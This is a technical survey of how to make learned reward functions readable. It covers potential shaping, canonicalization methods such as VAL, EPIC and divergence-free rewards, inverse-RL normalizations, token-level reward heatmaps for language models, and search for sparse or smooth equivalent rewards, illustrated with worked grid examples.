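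With an optimal reference policy, the best action scores 0 in every state and no action scores more. In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) study training algorithms that work toward this kind of reward, adjusting it repeatedly until the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is also the best in the long run. An agent can then act without planning ahead, but the reward is less suitable for a human reader because it hides the goal, as in the door example.

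Computing VAL requires a policy, samples of real transitions and an estimate of V. Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict V for a simple policy, such as one that acts at random, which is feasible in any environment where reinforcement learning is feasible. If the estimate is off by e(s) in state s, the plotted values are off by γE[e(S′)] − e(s). This error is residual shaping, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can restore some of the clutter that the formula was supposed to remove.

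### What VAL removes besides shaping

The next state s′ appears on the left side of VAL's formula but not on the right, so all outcomes of the same action get the same value. This removes S′-redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

for every state s and action a, where S′ follows the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot in A tries to reach G, succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips and stays in A. One reward function gives 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, and another gives 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping. Both average 0.8 per attempt, so every policy has the same expected return under both, and VAL produces the same plot for them.

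*STARC* relies here on a theorem by Skalse and Abate. It covers an environment with finitely many states and actions, all of whose states the agent can reach. In such an environment, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues build this into their definition of a canonicalization function c, which must meet three requirements:

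- c is linear, so that the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
- c(R₁) = c(R₂) if and only if R₁ and R₂ differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.

VAL qualifies, but EPIC's formula does not, because it leaves S′-redistribution in place. DARD, a later variant that uses the transition dynamics, does not qualify either. To compare two rewards, Skalse and colleagues canonicalize both, divide each by its size and measure the distance between the results. They prove that the distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike. More generally, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in return when an agent follows one reward and the other is correct.

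Their definition works for describing what a reward does in a known environment, but less well if the environment might change. If the robot gets better wheels and never slips, the reward for arriving gives 1 per attempt and the reward for slipping gives 0. A reader could have seen from the raw values that the second reward depends on slipping, but the averaging in the VAL plot hides this.

An engineer who only partly knows the dynamics can remove little more than potential shaping. Suppose the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, for example that an agent moves on a grid but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues' result shows that potential shaping is still the only term that is always safe to add, as long as different actions can lead to a state's different successors.

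The proof starts from an added term F that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and every permitted environment. If the reward is zero, all policies are optimal, so all policies must also be optimal under F alone. F therefore can't depend on the action. If F were higher for action a than for action a′ when both lead from s to s′, then a′ would be suboptimal in an environment where both actions reach s′ with certainty. Now consider two endless trajectories that start in the same state. The condition on the actions ensures that in some permitted environment the agent can follow either one with certainty. Since all policies are optimal under F, both trajectories have the same return, so the return of F depends only on the starting state. If we write this return as −Φ(s), then −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), so F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

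Some form of the condition is necessary. If every state offers only one action, no added reward term can change the agent's behavior, whether or not the term is shaping.

### The equivalent reward with the smallest squares

The canonicalization that Jenner and colleagues propose removes only shaping and uses only possible transitions. It borrows two operations from vector calculus. The gradient of a potential is the shaping term itself, (grad Φ)(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The divergence of a reward gives one number per state:

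(div R)(s) = Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions t out of s − γ Σ w(t)R(t) over transitions t into s.

The user chooses the weights w(t), which must be positive. The paper also allows weights for the states, but they do not affect the canonical reward. If reward were a fluid, the divergence at a state would be the flow out of it minus the discounted flow into it.

Every reward splits in exactly one way into a reward R′ with zero divergence and a gradient:

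R = R′ + grad Φ

R′ is the canonical form in R = R′ + grad Φ. Taking the divergence of both sides eliminates R′, whose divergence is zero, and leaves div R = div(grad Φ). The operator div grad is called the Laplacian, Δ, so Φ = Δ⁻¹ div R. Computing Φ means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. The solution is unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop of transitions. Shaping R with another potential Ψ adds Ψ to the solution, so subtracting the solution's gradient from the shaped reward also removes the added shaping.

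The canonical form is also the equivalent reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. Multiplying R′ by any gradient entry by entry, with the weights, and adding up the products gives −Σ Ψ(s)(div R′)(s), which is zero. The two are therefore perpendicular, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

Σ w(R′ + grad Ψ)² = Σ w(R′)² + Σ w(grad Ψ)².

Any shaping added to R′ can only make the sum larger.

With equal weights in the three-state example, the original reward has divergence 1 in A and B, where a reward of 1 flows out and none flows in. In G the divergence is 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. Solving the equations gives Φ(A) = Φ(B) = −3.50 and Φ(G) = −3.00. The canonical reward is then 0.70 for staying in G, 0.20 for entering it, 0.15 for leaving it, and −0.35 for every move that does not involve G. The sum of squared rewards is 300.75 for the shaped reward, 3 for the original, 2 for the EPIC version and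 1.10 for this canonical reward.

The least-squares reward is small but hard to read. Leaving the goal has a positive score, which a reader could mistake for a flaw. Squaring penalizes a few large entries more than many small ones, so least squares spreads a clear reward of 1 over the whole table. Using other measures of simplicity, such as the number of nonzero entries, generally requires a search instead of a formula.

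The advantage of least squares is its stability. Jenner and colleagues prove that the canonical forms it produces for two rewards differ by no more than the rewards themselves, measured by the same weighted squares. EPIC can increase the difference. In the example, it leaves the zero reward at zero but turns the divergence-free reward, with squares of 1.10, into one with squares of 2.

The weights still have to be chosen. Raising a transition's weight increases the penalty for giving it a large canonical reward, so the rewards of common transitions tend toward zero if the weights follow their frequency. Jenner and colleagues note that equal weights look natural for a finite list of states but not for continuous states, where a uniform weighting depends on the coordinates. For example, measuring a robot's speed on a logarithmic scale would change which reward is the smallest.

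Skalse and colleagues extend the idea to wider families, in which rewards can differ by S′-redistribution as well as shaping. Each family still contains exactly one reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares.

Jenner and colleagues model the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself, which lets the formula give that state a nonzero potential. Suppose the three-state task ends in G, entering G earns 1, and the loop in G earns 0. With equal weights, the formula then gives 0.005 for entering G and 0.085 for every step around the loop afterward. This canonical reward is correct as long as the loop's rewards are included, but a plot that stops at the end of the episode would omit them, and the goal would be barely visible. Requiring Φ(G) = 0 and solving only for the other potentials makes the returns correct without the loop, but the goal is still faint, with 0.02 for entering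 G and −0.10 for every other move. VAL doesn't need this fix if it computes V in the real task, because an end state that earns nothing already has a value of zero.

### Reference actions and fixed averages

Many economists settle the potential by setting the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing or keeping the status quo, to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes this to

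Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s),

where μ is a chosen distribution over actions in each state and g is a chosen function of the state. If μ puts all its weight on one action and g is zero, this is the economists' convention. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

The solution is again a form of shaping with a value function. Start from any reward u that explains the behavior, such as the log-policy, and let V be the value function of the policy μ under the reward u − g. The normalized reward is

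r(s, a) = u(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] − V(s).

It meets the condition because V(s) is the average of u(s, a) − g(s) + γE[V(S′)] over actions drawn from μ, so averaging r over the same actions gives g(s). When g is zero, r is the advantage function of μ, and the normalization is the same as VAL with μ as its policy.

The seemingly harmless choice of which action gets zero reward can therefore make a plot confusing. Setting the reward for staying to zero gives the same result as VAL with the policy that always stays. Staying is a poor reference action in this task because the agent earns its reward by staying in G. Setting the reward for going to A to zero instead gives back the original table. The expert should also take the reference action fairly often, since otherwise the data provide little information about its probability. Averaging over several actions avoids this problem.

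The function g can add information about how states compare. In the button example, setting the reward of button a to zero turns the log-policy's scores for actions a, b and g into 0, 0 and 0.90 in every state, which still hides the value of being in G. Setting g(G) = 1 and g(A) = g(B) = 0 makes the formula return the true reward exactly, but choosing these values requires already knowing that reward.

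Outside data can sometimes supply g, which adds information that the demonstrations do not contain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives the example of medical decisions, where historical records of outcomes under standard care could set the average reward in each state. The policy that produced those records then serves as μ.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) want to predict how people with different preferences would respond to a changed environment, such as a train network after one line closes. They need the true rewards for this, so they assume that each person's true reward satisfies the equation above for a known μ and g. This is a much stronger assumption than is needed to choose a representative with the equation. Any μ and g pick exactly one reward from each family, but if they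 are wrong, that reward won't be the true one, and nobody could detect the mistake from observations of the original environment.

### The average of all rewards that fit

One could average over all the rewards that explain the demonstrations instead of choosing a convention. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive formulas for this average, which they call the centroid. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest average return across these rewards is also the best policy for the centroid.

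The family of candidates is infinite, so the average depends on how one limits the family. Earlier work gave equal weight to all rewards with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favors policies that are optimal under more of those rewards. They instead limit the optimal value function and the optimal advantage, which gives all the relevant policies equal weight.

This also explains why the formulas are so simple. Any reward can be written as

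r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(S′)] + A(s, a),

where V is the optimal value function and A the optimal advantage. (For a maximum-entropy expert, both include the bonus for randomness.) The demonstrations constrain A but say nothing about V. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and only the average of A is left. Up to rescaling, the results for three models of the expert are:

- For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, in every state the expert visits.
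- For a maximum-entropy expert, it is log π(a|s).
- For an expert who chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their optimal values, it is log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state.

The maximum-entropy centroid, which averages over the rewards that the data cannot distinguish, is again the log-policy, the one reward that encodes only how the expert acts. Lazzati and Metelli similarly describe their centroids as favoring policies that replay the expert's actions. When they reversed the arrow keys in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting policies tended to press the same keys as the expert. Replaying the expert's actions can be a sensible default for an agent with no other information, but a plot of the centroid mostly shows what the expert did, which the demonstrations already showed.

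### How the formulas compare

The table applies the formulas to moves between A and G in the first three-state example. The centroid row assumes an optimal expert who starts in A and always goes to G.

| Formula | Condition in each state | Needs | A to G | Stay in G | G to A | Stay in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | None | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | None | – | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
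| EPIC, uniform | Random jumps average 0 | Distributions over states and actions | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| VAL, uniform policy | The policy's actions average 0 | A policy and samples of transitions | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| VAL, always to G | Going to G scores 0 | A policy and samples of transitions | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reference action: stay | Staying scores 0 | A reference action and samples of transitions | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
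| Reference action: go to A | Going to A scores 0 | A reference action and samples of transitions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence-free, equal weights | Outflow equals discounted inflow | Possible transitions and their weights | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Centroid | The expert's action scores 1, others 0 | The expert's policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, going from A to G and staying there returns 10 more than staying in A. Depending on the row, staying at the goal, G, looks good or neutral, and leaving it looks terrible, neutral or slightly good.

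Two rows happen to match the original reward, but no formula can return the intended reward in every task. If one designer intended the original table and another intended the shaped one, a canonicalization gives both the same output, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* about their own least-squares formula, which selects one of the rewards that explain an expert's behavior. They say that the formula should be seen as selecting a representative, and that removing the ambiguity would take an additional criterion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that if the expert does not follow the maximum-entropy model, the normalized reward still exists and is unique, but may not be the one that drives the expert.

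A reader can avoid the dependence on a formula by comparing routes of equal length that share their first and last states, instead of comparing single steps. For example, going from A to G and back has a discounted total reward 1 higher than staying in A for two steps, in every row of the table. With the reference action "stay", the trip to G gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and staying gives 0. With the divergence-free reward, the trip gives 0.34 and staying gives −0.66.

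Jenner and colleagues call this difference the curl of the reward. They prove that if any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later, a reward has zero curl everywhere only if it is pure shaping. Under this condition, two rewards with the same curl differ only by shaping, so the comparisons between routes contain all the information a canonicalization preserves.

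## Token-by-token reward heatmaps in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a per-token reward scores each one. Coloring the tokens by score produces a heatmap that anyone can read alongside the text. On a grid, comparing different routes with the same first and last states shows what shaping cannot change. Text has no such pairs of routes, so shaping can redistribute the scores among tokens much more freely.

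### Each text has only one history

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The episode ends with a token that marks the end of the response. Rewards are usually not discounted, so γ = 1.

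Since the state contains the whole text, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Two responses that differ in one early word never reach the same state again, even if all their later words are the same.

It follows that every per-token reward is equivalent to one that pays the whole total at the last token. This can be derived directly from the definition of shaping. Let C(s) be the sum of the rewards for the tokens written so far. In most environments C is not a function of the state, because an agent can arrive in the same state with different sums. In text it is, so it can serve as a potential. Set Φ(s) = −C(s) while the response is unfinished and Φ = 0 once it has ended. For every token before the last, C(s′) = C(s) + r, and the shaped reward is

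r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = r − C(s′) + C(s) = 0.

For the last token Φ(s′) is 0, so the shaped reward is r + C(s), which is the total. Here is the calculation for a response with three tokens:

| Token | Reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

A reader of the original scores would blame the second token and praise the third. The shaped scores lead to the same behavior, but a reader would see no token to blame.

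Two per-token rewards that give every complete response the same total are therefore equivalent, because both turn into the same last-token reward. Skalse and colleagues proved a similar general result for γ below 1 that excludes only transitions the agent can never reach. The derivation above covers the undiscounted case for text.

Shaping cannot change each response's heatmap independently, because responses that begin with the same tokens share the rewards for those tokens. Suppose another response differs from the one in the table only in its last token, and its total reward is 0.4. The rewards for the two last tokens then differ by 0.6 whatever the potential. But if two alternative tokens both leave the response unfinished, they lead to different states with separate potentials, so shaping can reverse which token gets the higher reward.

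### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without first training a separate reward model. The goal is a policy π that earns a high reward, minus a penalty with weight β for straying from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the same model before this training. The trained model then has an implicit reward for every token:

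β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

It is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if less likely. It takes almost no compute, so it is a popular choice for heatmaps.

Rafailov and colleagues show what this quantity measures when π is the optimal policy π*. Let V*(s) be the highest expected future reward from text s, after subtracting the penalty. As in the maximum-entropy model, β log π*(a|s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), but Q* now includes the reference model:

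Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The implicit reward is thus the true reward shaped with the optimal value function. It is like the log-policy reward from demonstrations, but measured relative to a reference model. If the true reward arrives only at the last token, each earlier token's color shows just how much that token changed the expected final score and nothing else.

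For example, suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and then write a period, which ends the response. The response earns 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, the reference model picks each half the time, and β = 1. Before the name, V* = log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁰) = 0.62. This is higher than the average reward of 0.5 because the optimal policy can shift toward the better answer, though it incurs a KL penalty for doing so. Canberra gets an implicit reward of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 and Sydney gets 0 − 0.62 = −0.62. The period gets 0 in both cases, even though the reward arrives at that token.

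The colors also depend on the reference model. If that model already outputs Canberra 99% of the time, V* just before the city name is 0.994. Canberra then gets only 0.006, so the correct answer is almost invisible on the heatmap, while Sydney gets −0.994.

A good response can also have a mostly negative heatmap. Rafailov and colleagues note that the implicit reward, averaged over the tokens the reference model would write, equals −β times a measure of how much the trained and reference models differ, so it is negative in any state where they differ. In the first version of the example, this average is 0.5 × 0.38 − 0.5 × 0.62 = −0.12. Engineers often train the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues expect the average implicit reward to fall during DPO even for the preferred responses.

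### One score per response

The older method trains a separate reward model that gives one score to a prompt and complete response, so shaping cannot shift reward between tokens. The score still has an unknown offset for each prompt, because the training data compare responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves every difference unchanged. In the decision process, this constant corresponds to the potential of the starting state. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning, therefore warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility.

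DPO has the same problem in another form. The implicit rewards of a response add up to its true total minus V* at the prompt, and V* cancels in every comparison between two responses to that prompt. The answer "Canberra" earns a true reward of 1 with either reference model, but its implicit rewards total 0.38 with one and 0.006 with the other. V* can also differ between prompts, so a response with a higher total is not necessarily better than a response to another prompt.

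*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings. These differences accounted for about 0% of the variance in the human ratings. The offset that pairwise preferences leave free can't fully explain this gap, because three of the six models learned from ratings instead.

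Subtracting each prompt's average score is not a reliable fix. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on the older HelpSteer data, where 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts. They estimated each prompt's average from separately generated responses, subtracted it, and kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages evidently contained some real information about which prompts had good responses.

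A better approach is to supply the missing information in training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.118 points. The model without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), so a test that only compared responses to the same prompt would have favored the wrong model for this purpose. Comparing raw scores across prompts is justified only if outside ratings show that the comparison works.

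### What token heatmaps have shown

Rafailov and colleagues published an early heatmap of DPO's implicit reward. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The heatmap marked both errors, while the rewards for the other tokens stayed about the same. Changes in expected score should look like this, but the evidence is a few examples of a hand-picked kind of error, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

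Later work was less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) displays DPO's token rewards for a preferred and a rejected response. The rewards are nearly uniform. They are lower for several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but do not reflect subtler differences between the two responses. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the implicit rewards during training. The token ranking moved closer to the final ranking over time, but the top 20% of tokens still overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. These tokens stand out on a heatmap, so stopping training at a different point could draw a reader's attention to different words.

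With perfect preference data on every possible response, only one set of DPO token scores would fit. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, which supplies one condition for each state and so determines the potential, as in the other canonical forms. But real data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and training depends only on the sum of the token scores in each one. Many ways of dividing that sum fit the same training data, so *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores of single tokens as weakly identified.

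Their alternative trains the running sum of implicit rewards, averaged over the length of the text, to predict after every token whether the final answer will be correct. A step's score is the running sum after it minus the running sum before it, which is a shaping term with a learned potential. Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first error in a mathematical solution. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. The implicit process reward uses the same log-ratio as DPO but learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect.

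| Base model | DPO | Implicit process reward | Trained running sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

The three methods were much closer at choosing the best of several complete solutions, scoring 46.7, 46.7 and 46.8 with the 8-billion-parameter model. So a reward can rank whole responses well even when its heatmap points to the wrong step. However, part of the gap on ProcessBench may be due to its solutions having a different format from the training data.

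Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, made a similar change to ordinary reward models. Such a model can output a number after every token, but normal training uses only the last one. When Nikulkov compared the outputs halfway through two responses, the better response had the higher output only 48 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a curve of these outputs is mostly noise. Nikulkov added training terms that make each output predict the final score. On the largest model, this raised halfway accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% with no loss of accuracy at the end. A DPO model of the same size reached 78.3% halfway but only 82.6% at the end, compared with 93.6% for Nikulkov's model.

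One of his plots shows a response that lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's curve is noisy throughout. The retrained model's curve drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as later numbers are correct. A heatmap of the changes would color some of those later numbers as good because they raise the predicted score from its low point after the mistake, even though they cannot repair the list.

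### Finding where expected success drops

A heatmap of value changes is still useful for finding where a response went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the ideal case for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If no later step can repair an error, the probability of success rises with every correct step and falls to zero at the first error. The change in probability is therefore positive before the error, negative at the error and zero afterward. Steps after the error get a zero whether or not they are sound, because the probability of success stays at zero.

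Kim and Yun do not have this probability, so they train with a rough substitute. Every step of a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the error and everything after it score −0.1. They show that the scores of any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, but they do not claim that the scores preserve the best behavior. A single potential cannot produce the scores for all proofs, because the same opening steps score 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails.

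The chance of success can also drop before the first error. In one failed proof about an unknown function, the model substituted particular numbers into an equation and then called a linear arithmetic tool that could not handle the remaining problem. Lean reported an error only at the call. The substitutions were valid but did not advance the proof, so an accurate estimate of the chance of success would probably have dropped before the call.

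One can test a suspicious drop by having a model finish the text many times from just before the drop and from just after it, then comparing how often the answers are correct. Kim and Yun credit a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues with scoring steps by this kind of success rate. The result depends on which model writes the continuations, because a strong model may recover from a mistake that a weak one cannot. The success rate can therefore fall sharply at a token for one model and only slightly for another.

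## Searching for the simplest equivalent reward, and what the plots showed

Fixed formulas don't account for readability, so the equivalent rewards they produce can be cluttered, as the least-squares table showed. Jenner and Gleave instead define a measure of readability and have a computer search for the equivalent reward that scores best on it. They built on work by Michaud and colleagues, who had examined learned rewards with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influence a network's output. The maps often highlighted irrelevant changes in reward, and Michaud's team suggested that rewards may need quite different tools from policies. Jenner and Gleave propose simplifying the reward first, then plotting it or drawing saliency maps of it.

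### How the search works

The user makes two choices. One is an equivalence relation, written ~, which settles which rewards count as interchangeable. The other is a cost J, a number that should be low for readable rewards. If r is the learned reward, the preprocessed reward r′ is the candidate with the lowest cost:

r′ = arg min J(r̂) over all r̂ ~ r

Jenner and Gleave treat rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. Rescaling would also be safe, but they leave it out because their plots can show rewards of any size. The search then comes down to finding a potential. They represent it by a neural network Φ_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and the candidates are

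r′_θ(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ_θ(s′) − Φ_θ(s).

The program samples transitions, looks up the learned reward of each one, adds the shaping term and computes J. It then adjusts θ by gradient descent to lower J, and repeats. The learned reward enters only as one number per transition, so J has to be differentiable but r does not. The learned reward can therefore be any program that returns a number, whatever data or training method produced it.

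Other researchers have explained a reward network by fitting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to its outputs. The simpler model usually isn't equivalent to the network, so a reader may end up studying a different reward. Shaping gives an exactly equivalent reward for any potential that is zero wherever an episode ends. If the search stops too early, the plot is harder to read than it needs to be, but it still shows a reward equivalent to the network's.

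### Sparsity and smoothness

Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of cost. The sparsity cost is low when most rewards are near zero:

J_sparse = E[f(r(s, a, s′))]

The smoothness cost is low when consecutive rewards are similar:

J_smooth = E[f(r_t − r_(t+1))]

Here r_t and r_(t+1) are the rewards at steps t and t+1. In both costs, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), and E averages over a chosen distribution of transitions. For small grids, this distribution is uniform over all possible transitions, and for larger tasks, it is the same one used for the plot.

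A sparse reward is easy to read because only a few transitions need attention. The most literal measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero rewards, but this count provides no useful gradient for optimization. It also works poorly for learned rewards, because noise makes almost all of their values nonzero. A smooth reward is easy to read because a person can follow its trend over time without checking every step.

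Jenner and Gleave offer several cost functions because they doubt that any single formula captures readability. Each describes a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for a reward to be readable. For example, a reward that is 2 in one region and 5 everywhere else is easy to understand, even though it isn't sparse. They suggest computing the reward that minimizes each cost and letting the user choose among the results. If the costs are on comparable scales, the user can see the rewards with the lowest costs first.

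A reward can also meet a condition without helping the reader much. For example, the equivalent reward that puts a response's whole total on its last token is very sparse but gives no information about the other tokens.

When the states fit in a table, the |r| version of the sparsity cost needs no neural network. Give each transition i an upper bound t_i on its absolute reward, and minimize the sum of the bounds subject to

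−t_i ≤ r_i + γΦ(s′_i) − Φ(s_i) ≤ t_i.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 potentials and about 500 transitions, which is small for such software. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Minimizing the number of nonzero rewards is much harder in general.

### "Simplest" depends on the cost

The three-state example shows how much the choice of objective matters, because minimizing the sum of absolute rewards makes more transitions nonzero. The original reward is 1 for entering or staying in G and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9, so its absolute values add up to 3. The linear program lowers that sum to 2.63 by setting Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 5.26 and Φ(G) = 4.74. Entering G then gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 − 5.26 = 0, and leaving G gives 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74 = 0. Staying in G gives 0.53, and each of the four moves that don't involve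 G gives −0.53, so five transitions are nonzero instead of three.

The next table compares this spread-out reward with the original and the shaped reward from the start of the example. The last column gives the total absolute change in reward over all 27 pairs of consecutive steps.

| Reward | Nonzero transitions | Total absolute reward | Total of log(1 + absolute reward) | Total change between steps |
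|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 12 |
| Spread-out | 5 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 6.3 |
| Shaped | 7 | 40.5 | 12.4 | 221 |

The shaped reward is much worse than the other two by every measure, but which of those two is best depends on the measure. The original is best by the count and by the logarithmic cost, while the spread-out reward has the lowest possible total absolute reward and the lowest possible total change. Either is reasonable to inspect. The original shows a reward for arriving in G, and the spread-out version shows a penalty for being away from G and a bonus for staying there. But a reader checking whether reaching the goal is rewarded would see a 0 for it in the spread-out version.

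The result for |r| also depends on the number of ordinary transitions. Suppose the environment has a fourth state, C, that works like A and B. The original reward now has a total of 4. Spreading it out in the same way gives nine ordinary moves a score of −0.53 each and raises the total to 5.26, so the linear program returns the original. In a large grid with one goal, ordinary moves outnumber the rest by far more than this, so minimizing |r| is much less likely to blur the goal.

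The logarithmic cost can rank rewards differently depending on their scale. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007), a paper on recovering sparse signals, uses the more general form log(1 + |x|/ε) and shows that it approximates the count of nonzero values better than |x| does. The smaller ε is, the closer the approximation. Jenner and Gleave's version fixes ε at 1, so halving every reward in the example would give the original a cost of 1.22 and the spread-out version 1.17, reversing their order. With ε = 0.1 and the rewards at full size, the original has a clearly lower cost, 7.2 compared with 9.2. The scale of a learned reward often has no meaning, so it would be sensible to rescale it before using this cost.

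A second complication is that the logarithm is concave. *Iterative Log Thresholding* (2013) explains that an objective with a logarithmic penalty can have a local minimum besides the global one, and that a method taking small steps can settle there. This happens in the three-state example, where any small change to the potential raises the penalty whether it starts from the original reward or the spread-out one. Gradient descent that reaches either reward will stay there.

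In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the potential doesn't change the differences between consecutive rewards, so the smoothness cost doesn't determine the overall level of the plot.

### Grids with known shaping

Jenner and Gleave first test whether the search can undo shaping when the right answer is known. They use their 10 × 10 grids, with a separate potential for each square and a separate reward for each transition. The Goal environment has a single rewarded corner square. In the Path environment, the reward encourages the agent to follow a particular diagonal path to the goal.

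They shaped each reward in three ways, each with a different potential: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed to reach it), the negative of that distance, and a random potential. They then ran the search on all three shaped rewards and the unshaped original, once for sparsity and once for smoothness.

In the Goal environment, the search left the unshaped reward mostly unchanged and turned all three shaped versions into something close to it, including the randomly shaped one, whose raw heatmap is especially confusing. The Path environment is a harder test for the sparsity cost because its unshaped reward is not sparse. That reward still has a lower |r| cost than its shaped versions, and the search recovered a similar pattern.

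The main heatmaps use |r| for sparsity and the logarithm for smoothness, but the other combinations produced nearly the same results. The largest difference Jenner and Gleave mention is that the logarithmic sparsity cost made the Path heatmap slightly less symmetric.

The search did well in these tests, but they don't yet cover learned rewards. Each input was exactly equivalent to a simple reward, so there was always a simple answer to find.

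### Grids with learned rewards

Next, Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the same two environments, one set from preference comparisons and the other from demonstrations with AIRL. They generated the preferences from the true reward and the demonstrations from an expert policy, rather than collecting either from people.

The rewards learned from preferences looked very noisy even after preprocessing. The goal square tended to stand out somewhat more than before, but neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were further from the true reward, and no choice of potential brought them close to it.

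The AIRL result is surprising. Demonstrations do not determine the potential, so one would expect an AIRL reward to contain a lot of shaping. But if moves always succeed and the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, shaping and scale are the only things that perfect demonstrations leave undetermined on possible transitions. Preprocessing should then be able to clean a fully trained AIRL reward. At least one of those conditions must have failed. The expert may have made too few mistakes to show how bad each one is, the demonstrations may have missed parts of the grid, or training may have stopped before reaching equilibrium. Jenner and Gleave's heatmaps do not show which of these happened.

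### Mountain car

For mountain car, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time while an expert policy controlled the car. Each plot shows five episodes. They used small neural networks for the rewards and potentials, except where a linear potential was enough.

They again started with known shaping. Two of their three hand-made potentials were linear functions of the state, and for these the search recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant shift. For the third, more complex potential, preprocessing made the curve much simpler but did not fully recover the true reward, and the |r| cost functions seemed to do worse than the logarithmic ones. Since a uniform shift is not shaping in a task that ends at the goal, readers should ignore the plot's overall level.

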